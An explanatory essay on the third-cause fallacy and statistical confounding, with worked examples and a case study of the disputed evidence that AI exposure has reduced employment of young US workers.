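# Ignoring a common cause: the third-cause fallacy and confounding

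## What the fallacy is, and how it differs from other causal mistakes

The third-cause fallacy is the mistake of concluding that one thing caused another when a third thing caused both. *A Fallacy Recognition Handbook* (LaBossiere, 2002) gives the example of Joe, who wakes during a thunderstorm, notices that the barometer has fallen a great deal, and concludes that the storm made it fall. His wife later explains that a drop in air pressure caused both the storm and the barometer's fall.

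A person commits the third-cause fallacy by inferring that A causes B because they are correlated, while neglecting a common cause, a third factor that influences both. Two things are correlated when they occur together, or rise and fall together, more than chance would produce. Textbooks also call the mistake "ignoring a common cause" or "neglect of a common cause". Statisticians call the same problem confounding and treat it as a matter of degree, since a common cause may account for all of a correlation or only some of it. Manninen (2018), in *False Cause*, finds the fallacy in many of the arguments that vaccines cause autism.

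### Where the fault lies

Writers on fallacies agree that cases like Joe's involve a fallacy but disagree about exactly what goes wrong. In LaBossiere's handbook, which grew out of a tutorial program whose text the Nizkor website republished as *Fallacies* (1995), the fault is a failure to investigate. Someone sees that A and B regularly occur together and concludes that A causes B without looking for a third thing that might cause both.

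Damer (2009), in *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, locates the fault in the argument itself. One of his five criteria for a good argument is that the premises give sufficient support to the conclusion, and he classes neglect of a common cause as a violation of that criterion. He says the arguer has "failed to produce the best explanation of the event in question". The *Questionable Cause* entry on the website Logically Fallacious lists "third-cause fallacy" and "ignoring a common cause" as other names for the broad error of concluding that one thing caused another simply because they are regularly associated. It also includes reversing cause and effect under that heading. The broad label is harmless, but it gives a critic little idea of what to check.

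LaBossiere's and Damer's accounts can differ on whether a mistake counts as the fallacy. In one of LaBossiere's cases, a doctor finds a large amount of bacteria in a sick patient and blames the bacteria for the illness. But a virus has weakened the patient, causing both the illness and the growth of the bacteria. Suppose the doctor had suspected a virus and blamed the bacteria only after every available test came back negative. If no existing test could detect the virus, she would still have been wrong, even though she had looked for a common cause.

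By LaBossiere's form, the doctor committed no fallacy, because she looked for a common cause. In Damer's terms, the answer depends on what "best explanation" means. She committed the fallacy if it means the true explanation, though it is hard to say what she should have done differently, but not if it means the explanation best supported by the evidence. Damer's wording favours the second reading, since he writes of neglecting "what appears to be a common cause", and the virus was not apparent to her. LaBossiere is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the handbook, while explaining a neighbouring fallacy, he describes this one as taking A for the cause of B when a third factor in fact causes both, and by that description the doctor did commit it. But he also opens the handbook by distinguishing errors in reasoning from errors of fact, and the doctor's error seems plainly factual.

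Damer's account handles a careless search for a common cause better than LaBossiere's does. In another of LaBossiere's examples, Bill wakes with a fever, later finds his muscles are sore, and decides the fever caused the soreness. A friend suggests that some microbe caused both, but Bill laughs off the idea. If Bill had briefly considered the microbe and then dismissed it for no reason, he would have looked for a common cause, in a way, so his reasoning would not fit LaBossiere's form of the fallacy. It would still be fallacious on Damer's account, because the microbe explains more than the fever does. "Neglect" therefore has to include failing to weigh an obvious common cause as well as failing to look for one.

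### The argument in full

People who argue from a correlation to a cause usually state one premise and leave the rest unsaid. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A and B are correlated.
2. The correlation is not a product of chance or of how someone selected the cases.
3. B does not cause A.
4. Nothing causes both A and B.
5. Therefore A causes B.

The third-cause fallacy is concluding that one thing causes another without the premise that no third thing causes both. Most of the other causal fallacies in textbooks come from leaving out a different premise that the conclusion needs.

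A correlation produced by chance is a coincidence, and it needs no common cause to explain it. Fallacy Files' *Cum Hoc, Ergo Propter Hoc* quotes an example from the historian David Hackett Fischer, in which the death rate in Hyderabad, India, tracked the membership of the International Association of Machinists almost perfectly between 1911 and 1919.

Selection can create a correlation between unrelated traits. A college might have 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of good or poor at sport and good or weak marks, so that sporting ability and marks are uncorrelated. The college turns away only the 100 who are poor at sport and have weak marks. Among the 300 it admits, half of the good athletes have weak marks and none of the poor athletes do, so the admissions policy has created a strong correlation between athletic ability and weak marks on campus. Selection can also hide a correlation.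 As *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) points out, a laboratory that breeds only white mice may be holding a common cause fixed, and its staff will then miss the correlation that this cause produces among mice in general.

In reverse causation, the premise that B does not cause A is false. Damer's example is the remark that Natalie gets good grades because she is the teacher's pet, when more likely she is the teacher's pet because she gets good grades. Causation can also run in both directions. LaBossiere notes that short-tempered parents may make a child difficult while the difficult child makes the parents' tempers shorter. In such a case, A causes B even though the premise is false.

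The related fallacy *cum hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("with this, therefore because of this") is the mistake of inferring causation directly from correlation. Manninen lists it and ignoring a common cause as separate forms of false cause. Fallacy Files instead treats a common cause as one of three explanations that the cum hoc reasoner has failed to rule out, along with coincidence and reverse causation. Its example is that children with bigger shoes have better handwriting, because both come with growth. The second classification seems more useful, since the name of the fallacy then identifies the missing premise.

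*Post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this") starts from a sequence instead of a correlation, and often from a single occurrence. Damer's example is an apartment manager who blames a new tenant for a broken furnace because the furnace had no problems before the tenant moved in. Knowing which event came first normally rules out reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A barometer, for example, usually falls before a storm arrives but does not cause it.

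Causal oversimplification is a different error, because the named cause may well be real. Damer's example is the claim that children are fatter and do worse at school because they watch five hours of television a day. He allows that television may be one of the causes. The mistake is treating it as enough to account for the whole effect.

### Whether the list of alternatives is complete

The argument works by elimination, so it depends on having a complete list of possible explanations. The usual reason for thinking the list is complete is a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. The principle is that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. Reichenbach added the condition that, once we know whether the earlier event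 happened, learning that one of its effects occurred does not change the probability of the other.

His own illustration was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version. Suppose the food is tainted on 100 nights in 1,000, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on the others. Both will be ill on about 64 of the tainted nights and 9 of the others, or 73 nights in total. If their illnesses were unrelated, the figure would be about 29. But on about 9 of those 73 nights, the food was fine. A correlation over many nights points to a common cause of the pattern, but, as the encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* stresses,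 it does not show that this cause was at work on any particular night.

Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, argues that the principle is false. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over time, for separate reasons. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's made-up figures, in which both quantities rise every year for eight years. Each is above its own average in four of the eight years, and they are the same four. Unconnected quantities should both be above average in about a quarter of the years, but these two are in half of them. Yet neither causes the other, and by hypothesis nothing causes both.

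Philosophers have answered in several ways, and none of the answers has won general acceptance:

- Kevin Hoover denies that there is a correlation in the relevant sense. Frequencies in a sample reveal underlying probabilities only under certain conditions. The encyclopedia compares drawing balls from an urn, where one draw must not affect the next, whereas this year's sea level depends heavily on last year's. The trouble is that this defence may rule out too much. An actor who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so Reichenbach's own example might have to go as well.
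- Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine and explains it as the result of pooling figures from different periods. He concludes that the principle does not apply to data with a trend, and that Sober's counterexample stands.
- San Pedro points out that the correlation vanishes once it is known whether a year falls in the earlier or the later half of the series. He admits that he cannot see how a date could be a cause. He takes the correlation to be a by-product of how people model the data, and so in no need of a causal explanation.
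- Arntzenius (1992), in *The Common Cause Principle*, had observed that this year's price and water level, taken together, would plausibly make later prices and levels independent of each other. Few people would call that pair of facts a common cause.

Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticizes both attempts to defuse the example and attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and rewords the principle instead. The debate continues with Hoffmann-Kolss (2024), who in *Bread prices and sea levels* proposes avoiding the difficulty by allowing only causal models whose causal relations would still hold if more variables were added.

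The dispute matters little to someone who only wants to know whether A causes B, since none of these writers thinks that the tide in Venice raises the price of bread in Britain. But it does add a possibility that the arguer has to rule out besides chance and selection, which is that A and B merely share a trend. The forum post *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* allowed only three explanations for a correlation that was not a coincidence: A causes B, B causes A, or something causes both. A commenter replied that the Moon is slowly receding from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way, so the two distances have a large negative correlation but no causal connection. The author then narrowed the claim to correlations that survive proper statistical treatment, such as removing the trend. Selection is an older exception. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) describes it as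 the most familiar exception to Reichenbach's principle, and proposes to treat even the puzzling correlations of quantum physics as cases of selection.

### When the charge is unfair

Read literally, the premise that nothing causes both A and B is almost never true, and Damer warns against exploiting this. In his example, someone learns that most elementary schoolteachers have children and concludes that teaching stimulates an interest in parenthood, or the reverse. Being an adult is a causal condition of both, but failing to mention it is not a fallacy. A love of children, however, might lead people into both roles, so it is a rival explanation for why they go together.

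Damer says only that adulthood is not a "significant" common cause. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* gives a reason: a factor that is always present cannot produce a correlation. If teachers are compared with other adults, everyone in the comparison is an adult, so adulthood cannot explain why the teachers are more often parents. Fondness for children varies among adults, so it could explain the difference. If teachers were compared with the whole population, including children, adulthood would be a serious objection. Whether a common cause is trivial therefore depends on who is being compared, and the premise the argument really needs is that no common cause accounts for the correlation.

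Damer also says that the critic should demonstrate how the common factor gives a more adequate explanation than the one on offer. His own example does not meet this standard, since he offers no evidence about how fond of children teachers are. A better model is a case that Fallacy Files takes from a 1987 article by the journalist John Judis. Gary Bauer, an official in the Reagan administration, had claimed that welfare causes child poverty, citing a study in which child poverty had risen most in the states that paid the highest benefits. Judis replied that median income had fallen or stood still in the ten states where welfare costs and child poverty rose, and had risen substantially in nine of the ten states where they rose least. Economic decline could have driven up both. Judis's figures support this rival explanation, which is enough to defeat Bauer's argument as it stood. They do not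 prove that benefits had no effect on poverty, which would take a comparison of states whose incomes had changed similarly.

LaBossiere notes that any fallacy might have a true conclusion, and that a person can reason fallaciously to "A causes B" when A does cause B. Showing that an argument hasn't ruled out a common cause removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. For example, someone who concluded that smoking causes lung cancer just because smokers got it more often than other people would have reached a true conclusion without considering a common cause.

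## How a common cause distorts a correlation, and how to test for it

Confounding occurs when a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, called a confounder, distorts the estimated effect. Confounding is a bias in an estimate, whereas the third-cause fallacy is a fault in an argument, and either can occur without the other. A researcher who publishes a confounded estimate but warns readers that a common cause may have inflated it has committed no fallacy. Confounding can also be present when the supposed cause does affect the outcome. A drug may help patients, but the estimated benefit may be double the true effect because doctors gave the drug mostly to healthier patients.

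Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, define confounding by what would have happened without the treatment. The effect of a treatment on a group is the difference between how the group fared with it and how the same people would have fared without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers use a different, untreated group as a substitute. Confounding is present if the substitute group fared better or worse than the treated group would have without treatment.

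### A worked example

Suppose a company employs 200 experienced programmers and 200 novices. In this company, 160 of the experienced programmers and 40 of the novices use an AI assistant. Experienced programmers finish 80% of their tasks on time and novices finish 40%, whether or not they use the assistant.

| Finished on time | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 128 of 160 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
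| Novices | 16 of 40 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| Everyone | 144 of 200 (72%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |

The gap within each group is zero, so the 24-percentage-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from experience. Being experienced adds 40 points to the on-time rate, and 80% of users are experienced compared with 20% of non-users, which gives 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. A manager who looked only at the bottom row might credit the assistant instead.

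Now suppose that the assistant does work and raises the on-time rate by 5 percentage points in each group. Users now finish on time 77% of the time and non-users still 48%, a raw gap of 29 points. A manager who concluded that the assistant helps would be right, but would overestimate the benefit almost sixfold by taking the whole gap as the assistant's effect.

The general rule is:

observed gap = true effect + (effect of the confounder on the outcome × its imbalance between the groups)

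*Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) gives the same rule for regression, where the bias is the product of two slopes. A factor that strongly affects the outcome therefore adds no bias if it is equally common in both groups, which is why adulthood was a frivolous objection in Damer's example of the schoolteachers.

The bias can also be negative. If 160 of the novices and only 40 of the experienced programmers used the assistant, the raw gap would be 5 + 40 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −19 points, so an assistant that helped everyone would appear harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

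In this simple form, the rule assumes that there is one confounder, that it adds the same amount to the outcome in both groups, that the true effect is the same for everyone, and that nothing else, such as selection or reverse causation, contributes to the gap. Greenland and colleagues point out that the amount of confounding depends on whose benefit one is trying to estimate. Suppose, for example, that the assistant adds 10 points for novices and nothing for experienced programmers. The raw gap is then 26 points. Users gain only 2 points on average, since four in five of them are experienced, so the raw gap overstates their benefit by 24 points. Current non-users would gain 8 points on average if they took it up, so the gap overstates their potential benefit by 18 points.

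### What adjustment and randomisation remove

Adjustment means comparing cases that are alike in the confounder. In the example, the manager would compare experienced users with experienced non-users, do the same for novices, and average the two gaps. If the assistant adds 5 points for everyone, both gaps and their average are 5 points.

This gets harder as the number of confounders grows. Ten yes-or-no factors divide people into 1,024 groups, and the company has only 400 programmers, so most groups would be empty and few would contain both users and non-users. Researchers then usually turn to a statistical model. They may fit a regression or group people by their estimated probability of receiving the treatment. Greenland and colleagues note that the answer then depends on whether the model is right.

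How well adjustment works also depends on how accurately the confounder is measured. Suppose the company's records put one in five programmers in the wrong experience group, at the same rate for users and non-users of the assistant. Adjusting for recorded experience would then leave almost 18 points of the original 24-point gap, even if the assistant had no effect.

Adjustment does not remove the effect of a confounder that nobody measured. Suppose the records of experience are perfect but nobody records how hard each project is. Within each experience group, 60% of users and 40% of non-users have easy projects, and an easy project adds 25 points to the on-time rate. By the rule above, this produces a gap of 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 5 points, which the data cannot distinguish from a real benefit of the assistant. Collecting the same data on 400,000 programmers would give a more precise estimate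 of the gap but would not reveal its cause.

Randomisation deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) explains that if the experimenter assigned A at random, the fall of the dice caused A, which rules out both reverse causation and a common cause. If the company handed out the assistant by lot, about half of the users and half of the non-users would be experienced. Easy projects, and any factor nobody had thought of, would also be about equally common in both groups.

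Random assignment balances the groups only approximately. If the company split its 400 programmers evenly at random, chance differences in experience would typically shift the gap by about 2 points in either direction. With 40 programmers, the typical shift would be about 6 points, which is more than the assistant's true effect. But these errors shrink as the trial grows, and the usual margins of error allow for them. Dropout is a worse problem, because if more struggling novices leave one group than the other, the remaining groups are no longer the ones assigned at random, and confounding can return.

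### Adjusting for the wrong thing

Unmeasured confounders remain after adjustment, but adjusting for every available factor can create new errors, because some factors correlated with both A and B are not causes of both.

One mistake is to adjust for a mediator, which is a step between the cause and the outcome. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) gives the example of the COVID-19 virus, which kills people partly by lowering the oxygen in their blood. A researcher who compared infected and uninfected people with equally low blood oxygen, and equally bad scarring, clotting and inflammation, would find that the virus made little difference to their chance of dying. The adjustment would have removed most of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

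Another is to adjust for a common effect of both, known as a collider. This creates a correlation, just as the college's admissions policy did between sporting ability and weak marks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. They are negatively correlated among hospital patients, though not in the general population. In a numerical example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), the true effect of one variable on another is 0.20, and adjusting for a common effect of the two changes the estimate to −0.19.

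It isn't always obvious whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator. At the University of California, Berkeley, graduate programmes as a whole rejected women more often than men, but individual departments rejected men more often. Women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Schield calls the choice of department a confounder. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* treats it as a plausible mediator, which seems right, since an applicant's choice of department can't influence their gender. Comparing men and women within departments is still a good way to find out whether departments treated them differently, but it leaves out any disadvantage women faced because of where they applied. The admissions figures are the same either way, so choosing between the two descriptions requires knowing how the factors influence each other. Vandenbroucke (2002), in *The history of confounding*,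 says that researchers must bring almost all their reasoning about confounding to the data beforehand.

### Fisher, Cornfield and the smoking gene

The common-cause objection was most famously used against the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. By 1958, many studies had found that smokers got lung cancer more often than other people, but none had randomly assigned people to smoke or not. Ronald Fisher, who had done much to establish randomisation in experiments, observed that no one could compel a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. He suggested that people's genes might influence both whether they smoked and whether they got lung cancer.

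Fisher raised the possibility that the same genes lead people to smoke and cause lung cancer, and he had some evidence for parts of this idea. According to Schield, 51% of the fraternal twin pairs in Fisher's data had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 24% of the identical pairs, which suggests that genes affect smoking. Fisher also noted that inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer. In an early survey by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled, which would be surprising if smoke in the lungs caused the cancer. But Fisher had no evidence that the genes that affect smoking also cause lung cancer.

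Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a common cause would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless, they argued, the factor responsible for the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

Fisher's explanation works best if only carriers of the gene ever get lung cancer. In that case, if smoking has no effect, smokers can have nine times the risk only if they are nine times as likely to carry the gene. If non-carriers sometimes get the disease too, their cases narrow the difference between smokers and non-smokers, so the gene has to be even more unevenly distributed. The gene therefore could not explain a ninefold risk if more than one in nine non-smokers carried it, even if every smoker did. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking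 and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, reports that the risk for heavy smokers was about 60 times that of non-smokers. To account for that, the gene would have to be present in at most one in 60 non-smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer at least 60 times.

Schield contrasts the required ratio of nine to one with the ratio of about two to one in Fisher's twin data. The comparison is unfair, as Schield partly concedes, because Fisher's percentages measure how often twins differ in their habits, not what share of smokers carry a particular gene. Cornfield's argument showed how strong Fisher's gene had to be, not that it was too weak, and nobody could name a plausible candidate. In a later commentary that Schield quotes, Vandenbroucke cautions that a large relative risk makes it hard to think of a confounder that could explain it but does not prove that there is none, and that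 a small relative risk does not prove that there is one.

*Causation, mediation and explanation* regards the rapid rise in lung cancer as an effective refutation of Fisher's genetic explanation, since a population's genes do not change much in a few decades. Fisher had suggested that better X-ray diagnosis and the growth of cities might explain much of the rise, and he pointed out that lung cancer was increasing faster among men although smoking had increased more among women. But lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and women had taken up smoking in large numbers later than men.

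Cornfield and colleagues also addressed the objection that the studies might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If they had, the difference between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as the studies went on, but Zwahlen notes that it grew.

### The E-value

Cornfield's argument sets a separate minimum for each of the confounder's two associations. But a confounder that only just met both minimums would be too weak to explain the whole correlation, because neither association has its full effect unless the other is extremely strong. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) offer a single number, the E-value, that accounts for this.

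Let *a* be the factor by which the confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome, and let *b* be how many times as common it is among treated people as among untreated people. The most by which such a confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio is:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the answer to the question of how large *a* and *b* must be, if they are equal, for B to match the whole of the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting both to *x* gives x² / (2x − 1) = RR, and solving for *x* gives:

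E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ninefold risk, the E-value is about 17.5. Cornfield's figure of nine is the limit that *b* approaches as *a* becomes enormous.

VanderWeele and Ding apply the method to a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections. The researchers adjusted for income and education but not for mothers' smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and dividing 3.9 by 1.6 would still leave a risk ratio of about 2.4. The E-value is about 7.3 for the study's estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of its margin of error, a risk ratio of 1.8.

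In the programmer example where the assistant has no effect, 72% of users and 48% of non-users finish on time, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and an E-value of about 2.37. If nobody had recorded experience, the manager could still say that a factor associated with both using the assistant and finishing on time, by a ratio of about 2.37 each, could explain the whole gap, but that a factor with both associations weaker than that could not.

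A confounder that falls short of the E-value on one side can still account for the ratio if it is strong enough on the other. Experience only doubles the on-time rate, so a manager who checked that figure alone might dismiss it as too weak. But experience is four times as common among users, which makes B equal to 8/5, or 1.6, enough to account for a ratio of 1.5. As VanderWeele and Ding say, a confounder that reaches the E-value on both sides may still not account for the ratio. If 1% of non-users and 2.37% of users had some rare skill that multiplied their on-time rate by 2.37, the skill would produce a ratio of only about 1.02. B is the largest ratio that a confounder of a given strength can produce, and a rare confounder produces a smaller one.

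The E-value also can't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. It depends only on the observed ratio, so a company whose assistant actually raised the on-time rate from 48% to 72% would get the same E-value, 2.37. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) criticises both Cornfield's bound and the E-value for giving a threshold without the probability that any confounder reaches it. It proposes Bayesian methods for estimating that probability. These methods address the right question, but their estimates will depend heavily on what the researcher assumes about unmeasured confounders.

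There is evidence that researchers use the E-value uncritically. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed papers that reported E-values and found that few concluded that confounding threatened their results. Those few had E-values similar in size to the rest, so researchers do not seem to have based their conclusions on the size of the E-value. The reviewers worry that because the E-value is so easy to compute, researchers could rely on it instead of thinking about particular confounders. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse it, but point out that 52 of the 69 papers in the review's comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. That is a good reason to want some check, but it does not show that reporting an E-value improves judgement.

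VanderWeele and Ding advise against setting a pass mark for the E-value and recommend comparing it with the strength of the confounders that the study measured. They also warn against treating a low E-value as proof that there is no effect. In one of their examples, breastfed children had 0.8 times the leukaemia risk of other children, which gives an E-value of only 1.8. Fairly weak confounding could explain that difference, but breastfeeding might still protect against leukaemia.

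## Claims about what AI does to jobs and productivity

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to some occupations and not others, so claims about its effect on employment rest on comparing occupations that differ in many other ways. The most disputed claim concerns young workers in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable fall.

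The researchers did not commit the third-cause fallacy. They told Thompson in an interview that their study was not a causal test, because they had not assigned AI to some firms and not others. The interview's headline, *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, used causal language without that caveat.

### What the payroll study compared

The data come from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the firms that had records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025, which left at least 3.5 million full-time workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure score, which is based on GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with an occupation's tasks. The score does not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

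A raw comparison of these groups would mix the effect of AI with anything else that happened to their employers. If young programmers tend to work for firms that borrow heavily, a rise in interest rates could cost them jobs even if AI did not exist. The researchers therefore compared jobs within the same firm and month. In words, their model is:

log(expected employment) = the firm's usual level for that exposure group + the firm's overall change that month + the change specific to that exposure group

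Suppose a firm employs 100 young people in the most exposed jobs and 100 in the least exposed, and cuts both groups to 90 because of poor sales. The model attributes the whole cut to the firm and estimates no effect of exposure. If the most exposed group instead falls to 76 while the least exposed falls to 90, the most exposed group's decline relative to the other is 1 − 76/90, or about 16%.

This removes any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs in the same proportion, but not one that hits exposed jobs harder than other jobs in the same firm. A firm could produce the same figures of 76 and 90 if it hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then stopped, but kept recruiting warehouse staff as before. So could a firm that shelved new software when borrowing became more expensive but kept shipping orders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues named pandemic overhiring as a confounder that this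 method would miss.

### The interest-rate objection

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Their main argument is that nearly half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT that August. Even in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

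Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that online job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March–April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these sectors are especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

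The common cause in this argument is the kind of work. Working with text and code at a company that depends on cheap capital makes a job more exposed to AI, and may also make it more vulnerable when interest rates rise. Interest rates are not strictly the common cause, because they did not make any job more exposed to AI.

The timing evidence is good reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the fall, but it fits the interest-rate explanation less well than the critics suggest. Postings turned down almost as soon as rates began to rise, so firms would have had to react very quickly or act in anticipation. The critics also note that postings for exposed jobs fell more sharply than others in early 2020, and they take this as a sign that these jobs are generally vulnerable to economic shocks. But ADP's records show that hiring fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic and that fewer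 people left them, so postings don't always track hiring.

### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general slump in hiring might seem to affect only the young. If an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and hires and lays off nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22–25 group, and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the workers who turned 26, so it stays at 500.

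This weakens one of the study's main checks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as a comparison, reasoning that a shock to an occupation should affect them too. The example shows that a hiring freeze can affect everyone who applies without changing the number of older workers.

Ageing alone does not explain why the fall was larger in exposed occupations. Hiring may have fallen further there, whether because of AI or something else. Or exposed jobs may more often require a degree, so people enter them later. Suppose a less exposed occupation has 100 workers of every age from 18 to 65. After the same one-year freeze, its 22–25 group still has 400 people, because the 21-year-olds have moved up into it. An identical freeze in both occupations would therefore open a 25% gap even if AI had no effect.

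The researchers have a reasonable answer to the second possibility. Their data show a similar divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the sample for that age group is smaller and more erratic. They cannot answer the first possibility in the same way. Job postings also partly support the critics, because postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing mainly beginners, junior postings should have fallen further.

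### The reply, and a paper that both sides cite

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), using estimates of how strongly interest rates affect employment in each occupation. They found that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They also split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity. In both halves, young workers' employment fell more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the average occupation.

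They conceded part of the timing argument. When they compared jobs within the same firm and month, the fall became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that the earlier declines were "likely (at least partly)" due to other factors. This implies that something besides AI had been lowering employment in occupations with high exposure scores. It also means that an objection based on what happened in 2022 has less force against the later part of the fall.

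Both sides rely on a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that changes in monetary policy disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easily automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their estimates for each occupation from it. The two uses are compatible, because "easily automated" in a paper published before ChatGPT presumably did not mean work that a language model could do, and the occupations at risk from older machines are often not the ones that score high on AI exposure today. The estimates for each occupation are more relevant to this dispute, and they support the reply.

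They favour it only slightly, however. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure is only about −0.33. The researchers note that the estimates are less detailed than the AI scores and do not distinguish young workers from others. The estimates also predate 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect industries that produce goods, so they may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected office work. If they misjudge which office jobs were sensitive to rates in 2022, adjusting for them would change the result little even if interest rates were the cause.

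### The 2026 revision

The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers data through June 2026 and has a new headline figure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 19% is not adjusted for any other factors.

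The within-firm result, which had been the headline, is much weaker now that the researchers have improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to the AI exposure scores and filled in some missing codes. Under the strict sample rules of the original August 2025 release, the most exposed group is now only about 5% behind the least exposed, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Looser rules give about 7%, which is significant. The second most exposed group shows a larger fall, of 11% to 12%, under both sets of rules. If AI exposure were driving the losses, one would expect the most exposed group to fare worst, but the estimates are too imprecise to read much into the difference between these two groups.

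The revision also reports the gap after adjusting for characteristics of each occupation. The figures below compare young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed groups.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
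| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Education is the only one of the three that makes much difference, and adjusting for it roughly halves the gap. The researchers say that education may be a rival explanation, for example if the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, or "the very channel through which AI operates". But education is not a mediator in the usual sense here, because the shares of workers with degrees date from 2017 and AI tools released in 2022 cannot have changed them. The main difficulty is that education and AI exposure overlap heavily. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates therefore removes much of the variation in exposure that the estimate depends on, which widens the interval. The halved estimate is a reason to be less confident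 in the original figure, but it does not show that education caused half of the gap.

AI explains some of the new evidence better than the alternatives do. The researchers used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell only in the first group. Interest rates, education and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

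The gap's persistence is weaker evidence than it appears. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), and the gap's growth since interest rates peaked is one of the study's arguments against the interest-rate explanation. But the ageing example implies that a gap can keep growing after its cause has stopped getting worse. Suppose that everyone joins an occupation at 22, and that from November 2022 hiring in exposed occupations stays 21% below its previous level relative to other occupations. Each year, one of these smaller intakes replaces another quarter of the 22–25 group. The gap would reach 14% by July 2025 and 19% by June 2026, compared with 15% and 19% in the study.

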